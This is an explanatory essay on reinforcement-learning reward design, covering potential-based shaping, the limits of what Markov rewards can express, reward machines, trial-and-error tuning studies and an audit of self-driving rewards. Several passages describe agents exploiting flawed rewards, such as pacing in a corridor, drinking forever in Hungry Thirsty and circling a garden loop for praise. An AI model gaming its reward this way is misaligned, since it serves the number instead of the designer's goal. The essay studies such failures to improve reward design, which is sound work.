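The proof requires the potential to be 0 in any state where an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes states where a time limit ends the episode. Shaping normally adds a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts it on the next step. The final state has no next step, so its potential would never be subtracted.

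This requirement explains why adding 1 to every reward in the corridor made pacing forever, which returns 10, better than walking out, which returns 3.52. Adding 1 to each reward is equivalent to giving every cell a potential of −10, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. But the exit must have a potential of 0, so the last step should add 10 instead of 1. With that correction, walking out returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 11 = 10.81, which beats pacing by 0.81, the same margin as in the original task.

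### What a limited learner finds

The theorem covers which policy is best but doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it in the time available. Müller and Kudenko tested how well an agent learned to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner with hints based on the ideal potential. When all its value estimates started at 0, the agent learned quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it did not settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. If the estimates are too high, even the right move turns out worse than predicted, so the agent keeps trying the others. If they are too low, a wrong move can turn out better than predicted, so the agent repeats it.

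Discounting can also cause the added reward to penalize progress. At γ = 0.9, a step from a potential of 0.5 to one of 0.55 has an added reward of 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.005, even though it brings the agent closer to the goal. The optimal policy stays the same, but the immediate feedback is misleading. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, so that each step of progress raises the potential by more than the last.

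To correct for the starting estimates, they also shift every potential by a constant, except where episodes end. The shift worked well on a grid where only the goal gave a reward. On a version with a reward of −1 per step, the shift lowered the potentials by about 20, so ending an episode in any way brought an immediate bonus of about 20. Some runs found the goal very quickly. Others kept returning to a square where the 250-step time limit had once cut them off, and did not recover before training ended. With unlimited training they would have found the goal, as the theory predicts.

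An imperfect potential can still be useful. In mountain car, Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential, although the car has to slow down whenever it changes direction. When they shifted this potential by a suitable amount, the agent learned to reach the top reliably, which it did not do without shaping.

The gains may be smaller on more complex machines. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the latter sped up learning only marginally. Learning was much less sensitive to the scale of the potential-based terms, though, which matters when a designer chooses the weights by hand.

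### Hints that change during training

A hint that helps an agent early in training may be of little use later, so many recent methods revise the added reward as the agent learns. In one method from Devidze's *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a teacher tracks the agent's current policy and chooses the rewards that should help it most. This teacher needs to know the optimal policy. Another of Devidze's methods has no teacher, and the agent designs its own extra rewards from what it has learned and explored so far. The tests used small environments, such as a set of rooms on a grid.

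*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds the potential using a model that processes both images and text, and keeps improving it during training. The paper relies on a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time. However, the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the potential that state had when the agent entered. Suppose the agent enters B when B's potential is 0.2, and the potential then drops to 0.1. When the agent leaves, 0.2 must still be subtracted from its reward. If only 0.1 were subtracted, the agent would keep part of the hint.

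Bahrpeyma, who compares twelve families of adaptive methods, finds that existing theory gives limited guidance on how changing hints interact with modern learning systems. Many of these systems store past experience and reuse it, so a single update can combine rewards from different versions of the potential. The theory also doesn't establish how fast a hint can change before it destabilises learning.

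Researchers who train language models have used the formula without claiming its full guarantee. *TACO* (2026) trains models to use software tools and rewards them for increases in an estimate of how well an attempt is going. The potential-based theorem motivates this reward, but the method applies the reward to whole attempts and rescales it across groups of attempts. The paper therefore uses the theorem to argue that the method is sound, but doesn't claim that the guarantee holds for the complete system.

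*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes a similar position on mathematical proofs, which a program called Lean checks step by step. An ideal potential would stay high while the steps were correct and drop sharply at the first error. Computing it exactly would require the true value of every unfinished proof. The researchers don't have these values, so they use the ideal potential only as a guide to what a good hint should look like.

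## Which goals a sum of rewards can express

Potential-based shaping preserves the goal that the original reward conveys, so it doesn't help if no reward can convey what the designer wants. According to the reward hypothesis, a suitable reward always exists. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed that it makes good sense to think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum" of a single number that the agent receives. The cumulative sum is the return, and its expected value is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

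Sutton's wording leaves open what a goal is and when a reward captures one. If a goal is just one policy with a fixed action for each state, the hypothesis is true and nearly trivial, because the designer can penalise every departure from that policy, as with the robot that had to go through the kitchen. Finding a suitable reward gets harder when the designer would accept several policies, or cares how the bad ones rank.

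### Alice and Bob

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who chooses a task and then looks for a reward function that conveys it to Bob, an agent that maximises return. The reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The environment and the discount factor are fixed in advance.

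Alice can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses this task if every policy in the set has a higher return from the starting state than every policy outside it. (A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to have equal returns.) She can also order policies, which lets her distinguish between bad ones. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, the instruction to reach the goal quickly doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, but an ordering can. Or she can order trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or just to reach a subgoal in under 20.

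For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot paints the left door of a house and then the right door, each in red or blue. Alice wants the doors to match but doesn't mind which colour they are. The state records only which door the robot is facing, so a policy is a choice of colour for each door. Of the four policies, only red-red and blue-blue are acceptable.

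Write L(red) for the reward for painting the left door red, R(blue) for painting the right door blue, and so on. The right door comes one step later, so its reward counts γ times as much. Red-red has to beat blue-red:

L(red) + γR(red) > L(blue) + γR(red), so L(red) > L(blue).

Blue-blue has to beat red-blue:

L(blue) + γR(blue) > L(red) + γR(blue), so L(blue) > L(red).

No pair of numbers can satisfy both. The discount factor makes no difference, because the term for the right door is the same on both sides of each line and cancels. Making the reward depend on the next state doesn't help either, since the robot moves to the same place whichever colour it uses. The proof also covers orderings of policies and trajectories, because each policy here produces exactly one trajectory.

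Abel and colleagues' proof uses the opposite example, in which Bob must choose different actions in the two states. Swapping the names of the colours at one door turns either problem into the other. The paper also gives a more natural case, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

Alice could pick red and give a reward of 1 for each red door. Red-red is then the best policy, with a return of 1 + γ. But blue-blue, which she likes just as much, returns 0 and ranks below both mismatched pairs. This can matter even though the best policy is right. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

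To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found sets that no reward could express, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are more than isolated oddities, but it gives little idea of how often a designer would meet one, because random sets are not much like the tasks designers have in mind.

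### Five axioms

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories, such as an even chance of either of two histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms, and they have published a version of the proof in Lean.

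The first four axioms come from the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires that, for any two histories, the designer either prefers one or finds them equally good. Some philosophers doubt that this is always possible, for example when justice conflicts with mercy. Being unable to compare two outcomes is different from finding them equal. If a designer thought a patient's privacy and safety were exactly balanced, any small gain in privacy would decide the choice. If small gains on either side don't decide it, the designer has no common scale for the two. Returns can't represent this, because any two returns are either equal or one is larger.

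Transitivity, the least controversial of the axioms, rules out circular preferences. If a designer preferred the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the lobby, and the lobby to the kitchen, the kitchen would need a higher return than itself.

Independence requires that a preference between two options not change when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option. Preferences that include a limit on average risk can violate it. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its daily chance of a collision at or below 10%. On the fast route it delivers 10 parcels a day with a 20% chance of a collision, and on the slow route it delivers 6 with no risk. The fast route breaks the limit, so the designer prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin toss each day decides whether the robot stays in its depot. The fast route then averages 5 parcels a day with a 10%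 risk, which is within the limit, and the slow route averages 3, so the designer prefers the fast one.

No reward can reproduce this switch. With 1 point per parcel and a penalty for collisions, the fast route has the higher expected reward if the penalty is below 20, and the slow route does if the penalty is above 20, with or without the coin toss. If the robot works every day, the best plan within the limit is to choose the fast route at random half the time, which averages 8 parcels at a 10% risk. A penalty of exactly 20 makes this plan optimal, but it also makes taking the fast route every day optimal.

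Under the continuity axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A designer who ranks avoiding injuries strictly above making deliveries violates this axiom. Let A be one parcel and no injury, B no parcel and no injury, and C an injury. Any gamble with a chance of injury, even one in a billion, is worse than B, and with no chance of injury it is better, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. A reward of 1 for the parcel and −1,000,000 for the injury comes close to this ranking, but it still makes the delivery worthwhile when the risk is below about one in a million. People accept small risks of injury when they drive to the shops, so perhaps not many designers really hold this priority.

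These four axioms are already enough to give every history a utility, u, such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The designer could then set the reward for each step equal to the change in utility it brings. The rewards would add up to the utility of the whole history by the same cancellation as in potential-based shaping. But the reward for a step could depend on everything that came before it.

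The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Take two possible continuations, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that this multiply the difference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, and r(t) is the utility of the step t alone, this becomes

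u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is the usual formula for a return, one step at a time. The discount can vary from step to step here, so Bowling and colleagues use a looser version of the hypothesis than one with a single fixed discount factor.

The matching doors violate the fifth axiom, which allows an earlier step to shrink or erase the difference in value between two continuations, but not to reverse which one is preferred. Alice prefers a red right door to a blue one after a red left door, and prefers the reverse after a blue left door.

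Bowling and colleagues describe their result as neither a simple confirmation nor a refutation, and conclude that goals with a limit on average risk do not always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". The remaining dispute is over whether a preference that breaks an axiom is still a goal. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, count gathering food while keeping the risk to survival within a limit as an ordinary goal for an animal. They accept that a fixed formula can combine several drives, such as hunger and thirst, into a single number, but they object that many drives work as limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximise. The delivery robot's rule supports their view, since it is coherent and easy to state, and an engineer might well want it.

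### When the designer sees more than the agent

So far the reward has depended only on what the robot can observe. Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer with a separate stream of observations and show that the theorem then applies to preferences over what the designer sees.

Suppose Alice stands across the street and can see both doors, while the robot's camera shows only the door in front of it. She can give a reward of 1 when the second door is finished and both are the same colour. This reward depends only on her current view, so it is Markov for her. Red-red and blue-blue each have a return of γ and the mismatched pairs have a return of 0, as she wanted. The earlier proof ruled out only rewards computed from the robot's narrower state.

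Painting the right door blue sometimes earns the robot 1 and sometimes 0, and nothing it can see at that moment explains the difference. It can still learn to match the doors by always using one colour. But if somebody else has already painted the left door, the robot cannot tell which colour to paint the right door.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate examine three kinds of task that designers might want. They fix the discount factor and test whether a reward can reproduce the desired ordering of all policies. The first kind of task has several objectives, each with its own reward. A weighted sum of these rewards can't express every trade-off, but they prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces the desired ordering, a weighted sum does too, so designers couldn't express more trade-offs with a more complicated formula.

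For example, suppose a cleaning robot serves two floors and the designer judges it by the floor it serves worse. One policy cleans 10 rooms upstairs and none downstairs, another does the opposite, and a third cleans 4 on each floor. The designer ranks the third policy first because it cleans 4 rooms on its worse floor. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the rooms cleaned on each floor, with both weights equal to 1, the third policy scores 8 and the others score 10. If the weights are unequal, the policy that cleans only the floor with the larger weight still outscores the third, so no positive weights rank the third policy first.

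Risk causes a different problem. A cautious designer might prefer a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a utility that grows more slowly than the number of points, such as the square root of the points. The certain option then has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble has an average utility of about 1.66.

This works for a single choice, but an agent adds up rewards over many steps, and the sum of their square roots is not the square root of their sum. This kind of caution also depends on how much the agent already has. If it has already collected 100 points, the certain 5 brings its utility to about 10.25 and the gamble averages about 10.27, so it should gamble. A Markov reward can't depend on the running total unless the state records it. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two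 Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. Such a change can't make an agent more cautious. In a particular environment many trajectories are impossible, and a designer who knows which ones can sometimes avoid this limit.

Their last group is modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, an agent might be required to always keep a way back to its starting point, even if it never goes back. In a building where one door locks behind the agent, the designer can express this with a penalty for going through that door. In another building the same door might open from both sides, and the penalty would discourage a harmless move. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable reward in each known environment, but that no single reward works in all environments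 unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. They argue that having a suitable reward for each known environment is not enough, because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments the designer hasn't mapped.

### Adding memory

A common reply to these results is that the designer should include more information in the state. If the state also records the colour of the left door, a reward for matching is Markov again. Similarly, adding a cautious agent's running total to the state lets the agent take it into account.

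The reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues, like the one for fetching coffee, do this with a finite list of extra states, and certain events move the machine between them. For the doors, the machine needs four states: "nothing painted", "left door red", "left door blue" and an end state. In "left door red" and "left door blue", it gives a reward of 1 for painting the right door the same color as the left. The agent bases its choices on both the door it is facing and the state of the machine.

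Adding machine states gives the agent more to learn. With 1,000 environment states and three machine states, it has to deal with 3,000 combinations. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on which of 20 rooms it has already visited, the machine needs over a million states. Showing the machine to the agent, as in the coffee example, recovers some of the lost learning speed, but the designer still has to decide what the machine should remember. Recording everything would avoid that decision, but even with only four possible combinations of observation and action at each step, there are about 1.1 trillion histories of 20 steps, so the agent would almost never see the same one twice.

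Somebody also has to write what Toro Icarte and colleagues call the labelling function, the program that detects the events. If it labels red primer on the left door as red paint, the machine moves to the wrong state and may then reward the wrong colour on the right door.

A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. It can check whether a robot has made three deliveries but not, in general, whether the robot has made as many deliveries as it has received orders. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) replaces the finite machine with a language that can store and compare values, so rewards can depend on counts and on details of past observations.

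Memory fixes violations of the fifth axiom but not of the others. The delivery robot's limit applies to an average over many possible days, and a complete record of today's trip doesn't include the other ways the day could have gone. The agent also can't learn from a record of the past whether a door it has never tried will lock behind it. Memory also makes the hypothesis less interesting, because if the state can include the entire history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to guarantee a reward. The difficulty is then in building the state rather than writing the reward.

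### A reward that exists and a reward someone can write

Abel and Ho treat a reward function as syntax whose meaning is the preference over policies it produces, given a rule for adding up rewards. Two different reward functions can therefore have the same meaning. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes the rewards but not the preference. The impossibility proofs concern what sums of Markov rewards can express. Other ways of specifying goals, including those with constraints or explicit attitudes to risk, can express more. Markov rewards remain attractive partly because an agent can compute the value of one state from the values of the next, which makes them easy to work with.

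A reward function that expresses a goal can exist even if nobody is able to write it. In the version of the door problem where the state records only the robot's position, Alice can't write a suitable reward because none exists. The problem of assigning blame in Gran Turismo was probably different. If the stewards judged two collisions differently, the collisions presumably differed in something the game had recorded. A function of those records that matches the stewards' verdicts may well exist, even though Sony AI's designers couldn't write it.

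Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. It calculates how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so every demand that one policy have a higher return than another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Standard methods can solve these inequalities together or show that they have no solution, as happens with the contradictory demands on the left door.

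A test of the reward-building algorithm used a 4-by-3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways at each move. Alice would accept only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. With the reward that the algorithm built, Q-learning soon found one of them. With the reward that most people would have written, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy that differed slightly from both.

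To use the algorithm, Alice has to supply a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. Even with 10 states and four actions, there are over a million possible policies. She also needs to know which environment Bob will work in, because there may be no single reward that expresses a task in two environments, even if the task can be expressed in each one separately.

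Bowling and colleagues' procedure starts from preferences instead. It finds the gambles between outcomes that the designer would be equally willing to take or leave, and turns them into rewards and discounts. For example, if doing a step twice is worth 1.9 times as much as doing it once, the discount for that step is 0.9. The number of comparisons grows with the number of possible observations and actions, which is enormous for a robot with a camera. The designer also has to know each answer precisely. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Michael Littman and others on how hard it is to assign a meaningful value to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

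## The mistakes people make when they write and tune rewards

Nobody has an official price for a scuffed wall or a dropped fork, so a designer usually picks some numbers, trains an agent and sees what happens. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this job a precise form, the reward design problem. The designer has a measure of success, M, that scores whole episodes. Training on a candidate reward function r produces an agent, and that agent has some average score on M. The best reward, r*, is the one whose agent scores highest:

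r* = the r that maximises E[M(τ)], where τ is an episode played by the agent trained on r.

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The definition doesn't require r to resemble M. If M is too sparse for a particular agent to learn from, the agent may score better on M when trained with a different reward than when trained with M itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, likewise treat the agent's rewards as something to choose to serve the designer's goals. The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task.

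The standard test problem is a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner, water in another, and walls block some moves between cells. In each of 200 steps, the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent isn't thirsty. At every step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. M is the number of steps without hunger, so a good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

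A reward function for this task needs only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the designer's measure and two rewards from a study described below, whose participants had code names such as P25.

| State | Designer's measure | P25's reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
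| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a version of the task that never ends, the best reward that Singh and colleagues found gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, 1 when it was fed but thirsty, and 0.5 when it was fed and not thirsty. The slightly smaller penalty for hunger once the agent has drunk nudges it towards the water. Few people would think of giving a fed agent twice as much reward when it is thirsty as when it is not.

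### Tuning by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 experienced practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. A reward designed this way may suit the algorithm used for tuning better than it suits the task. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. A reward is overfitted if it works better than some alternative under the conditions the designer tried but worse over a wider range of algorithms and settings.

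To find out how much those conditions matter, the researchers trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty, then repeated the experiment with other discount factors and learning rates. (The learning rate sets the size of each update and was one half in the corridor example.) With the reward −1, −1, −1, 0.1, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training at γ = 0.8, but about 12,600 at γ = 0.99.

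The researchers also ranked all the rewards by their results under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, it was 0.07, so a reward that beat another at the first setting also beat it at the second about 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

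Some of this disagreement is expected because the discount factor is part of the goal, as the corridor example showed, so changing it changes the task. But the learning rate isn't part of the goal, and tau between two learning rates was still only 0.11. Averages over ten agents are also noisy, and noise pushes tau towards zero, so the true agreement is probably somewhat higher than these figures.

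Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards and four algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. Training 30 more agents with each algorithm narrowed the gap to roughly 139,000 against 15,000. Some narrowing was expected because this reward was picked as the most extreme case out of many, but the gap remained large. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the designer's measure itself.

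Tuning a reward with a single algorithm can be a problem for research as well as for design. Suppose a team tunes a reward using its new algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm and gets worse results. The results may be worse because the component is useful, or just because the reward suits the full algorithm.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. These "experts" varied widely in experience. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates, and all 30 had at least done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a thorough course on it. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents would get a bonus. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid.

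To check a reward without depending on a learning algorithm, the researchers computed the best policy for it, using the participant's discount factor, and counted how long that policy kept the agent fed. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in their easiest positions, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that would have misdirected even a perfect learner, although they had only four numbers to choose and the researchers had told them how success would be measured.

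P25's reasoning shows how this happens. P25 gave 1 to the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being both. P25 considered it better to have drunk than to have eaten, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. This is a sensible ranking of individual moments, except perhaps for the order of the middle two, but the agent adds up the rewards across moments.

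Suppose the agent is at the water, has just drunk, and the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the 4-by-4 grid. If it is lucky, it doesn't get thirsty on the way. It walks for nine steps at 0.3 each, then eats for ten steps, becoming thirsty on the last one, and walks back for nine steps at −1 each. Ignoring discounting, the trip earns

9 × 0.3 + 9 × 1 − 0.35 − 9 × 1 = 2.35

over 28 steps. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking instead, it earns 0.3 per step, or 8.4 in the same time. The best policy for P25's reward is therefore to drink forever and never eat, which scores 0 on the designer's measure.

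Changing the 0.3 to 0 would not fix this. Drinking would then earn 0, but the trip would earn −0.35 because the penalty for walking home hungry and thirsty cancels out the reward for the meal. Under the designer's measure, the trip earns 10 and drinking earns 0.

P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect reward at the water instead of looking for food, and that a penalty for being both hungry and thirsty would make this worse. Yet P23's reward has both features. It works when the food is three steps from the water, where a lucky trip earns 10.85 over 16 steps and drinking earns 8 in the same time. When the food is nine steps away, even a lucky trip earns 13.55 over 28 steps, less than the 14 earned by drinking. A designer who tested this reward only with food close to the water would have no reason to suspect a problem.

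Most participants (83%) said they weighed how good each state was, as P25 did, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Almost all (97%) also added hints to their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain measure. People seem to shape rewards out of habit as much as need. A designer can detect these mistakes without the theory of potentials by adding up the rewards for one round trip.

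The researchers also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. They retrained agents on all the rewards each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. P20, for example, discarded a reward that, with DDQN, led to 138,092 steps without hunger, and submitted one that led to 1,031.

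The 68% figure is less reliable than the 53% figure. "Clearly better" meant 20,000 extra steps without hunger, which is 2% of the million steps in each training run. People who tried more rewards also had more chances to count as overfitting, and the test did not account for the algorithm each person had chosen. The test still shows that participants often moved away from a reward that would have worked better elsewhere.

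Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. They also see their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a full statement of it. However, they studied only one small task, for which the right measure is known.

### An audit of driving rewards

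Real driving has no agreed measure of performance. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They worked out the reward in detail for ten of the papers, usually with help from the people who wrote it. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

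A simple test of a reward function for driving compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer that the car stay parked, so staying parked should have the higher return.

CARLA, a driving simulator, came with a reward that gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts up to 2 points for leaving the lane and a tiny amount for collision damage. Knox and colleagues assume a 1 km route and a crash after 500 metres, at 60 km/h, that takes the car fully out of its lane. The crashed trip gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed and loses 2, for a total of 501. A successful trip scores 1,003, and a car that stays parked scores 0. The penalty for crashing would have to be about 500 points larger before staying parked scored higher than crashing.

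Nine of the ten rewards allowed this calculation, and seven gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. Under one of those seven, the parked car had a return of −3,711, mainly because the reward penalised it at every step for not driving at the desired speed.

The test has some weaknesses. Knox and colleagues had to estimate several route lengths and speeds, and they summed rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where crashes injure no one. But the gaps are so wide, 501 to 0 in CARLA's case, that different assumptions would be unlikely to reverse many of them.

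The two rewards that passed faced a harder test, which asks how much risk of a crash they would accept. By the continuity axiom, some gamble between a successful trip and a crash is exactly as good as staying parked. Let p be the chance of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

One of the two rewards trains a car to cross an intersection. It gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. Knox and colleagues calculate returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. Driving and waiting therefore have equal expected returns when the probability of a successful crossing is 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.83. This means the reward favours driving over waiting as long as the car completes more than about five crossings for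 every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the threshold is one crash every 0.11 km. For the other reward, it is one crash every 1.02 km. The researchers estimate that a driver who crashed that often would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American.

Risk per kilometre is hard to measure for these two rewards, because they were written for short stretches of difficult driving, while the figures for teenagers cover all kinds of roads. Counting crossings is fairer, but one crash for every five successes is still far too many. With the other numbers unchanged, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require 100,000 successful crossings per crash.

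Designers have a reason to avoid such numbers. Early in training the car crashes often, and if the penalty for crashing is very large, the car may learn never to move, much as Gran Turismo Sophy pulled over and waited when its collision penalty was too large. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The small penalty is a temporary training aid, and the final reward still reflects an acceptable level of risk.

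The audit includes six further checks, such as whether a reward counts the same harm twice or leaves out something that matters. At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, often to encourage behaviour that is usually, but not always, good. One paper penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. That may be why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles. But a designer watching a car that rarely crashes wouldn't see that its reward function ranks crashing above staying parked.

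Even an obvious term can be hard to get right. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway then averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Most commuters would much rather have the second taxi. To set the weights, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. Governments already do this for some harms. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A designer could then add the terms together without inventing exchange rates, but would still have to put a price on an unpleasant ride.

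### Rewards as messages

P25 used rewards to grade how good each state was. People do something similar when they reward each of a learner's actions as it happens. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues had 39 people train virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path around a garden. After each step, the person chose a response on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

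The researchers compared two ways a dog could interpret these responses. A reward-maximising dog tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, like a standard reinforcement learning agent. The other kind treats each response as feedback on the action it just took, so it repeats actions that earned praise and avoids those that earned a scolding, without trying to maximise the total.

The difference matters if the dog can earn a positive total reward on a route that returns to its starting point. One six-step route follows the path partway, then cuts back to the start through the garden. People scolded the dog for walking through the garden but praised it for the good steps, and the whole loop earned 1.20 on average. The total was positive under the responses of 36 of the 39 people. Entering the house earns at most 1 and ends the episode, whereas a reward-maximising dog can keep repeating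 the loop. It would therefore learn to circle through the garden, while a dog that treated the same responses as comments would learn to go home.

Seventeen people made the problem worse by praising the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, because a dog trained this way can earn praise by pacing back and forth. Potential-based shaping would prevent this by making praise and scolding cancel out whenever the dog returns to where it started, but a teacher who simply praises good steps and scolds bad ones has no reason to balance them that way.

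Of the participants, 92% said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. They therefore expected the dog to value such a total, but didn't apply this when deciding how to respond. This makes it less likely that they responded as they did because they don't expect dogs to plan ahead.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The loop earned less reward this time, 0.67 on average, but 24 people still gave it a positive total. Some people gradually praised the dog less as it improved, much as a parent stops handing out stickers for using the toilet. This reduces the problem, but it makes the reward for an action depend on what the learner already knows, which a fixed reward function can't express.

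*People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to three sets of experiments and found that people were strongly biased towards using feedback to communicate. *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues) similarly reports that people expect a punishment that sends a clear message but leaves the recipient no worse off to work as well as one that leaves them worse off.

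These teachers' responses contained enough information to teach the right route, so the teachers weren't careless. But a standard learning algorithm would treat the numbers differently from how the teachers meant them. The same goes for P25, whose four numbers make more sense as opinions about four situations than as amounts to add up.

### When untrained people did well

The user study by Rani and colleagues seems to point the other way. In its main part, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a car that had to recharge. They then tried to specify what they had seen, once as a list of facts that should be true at the end and once as a table of rewards. About 47% of the reward tables led to the behaviour in the video, compared with 18% of the lists of facts.

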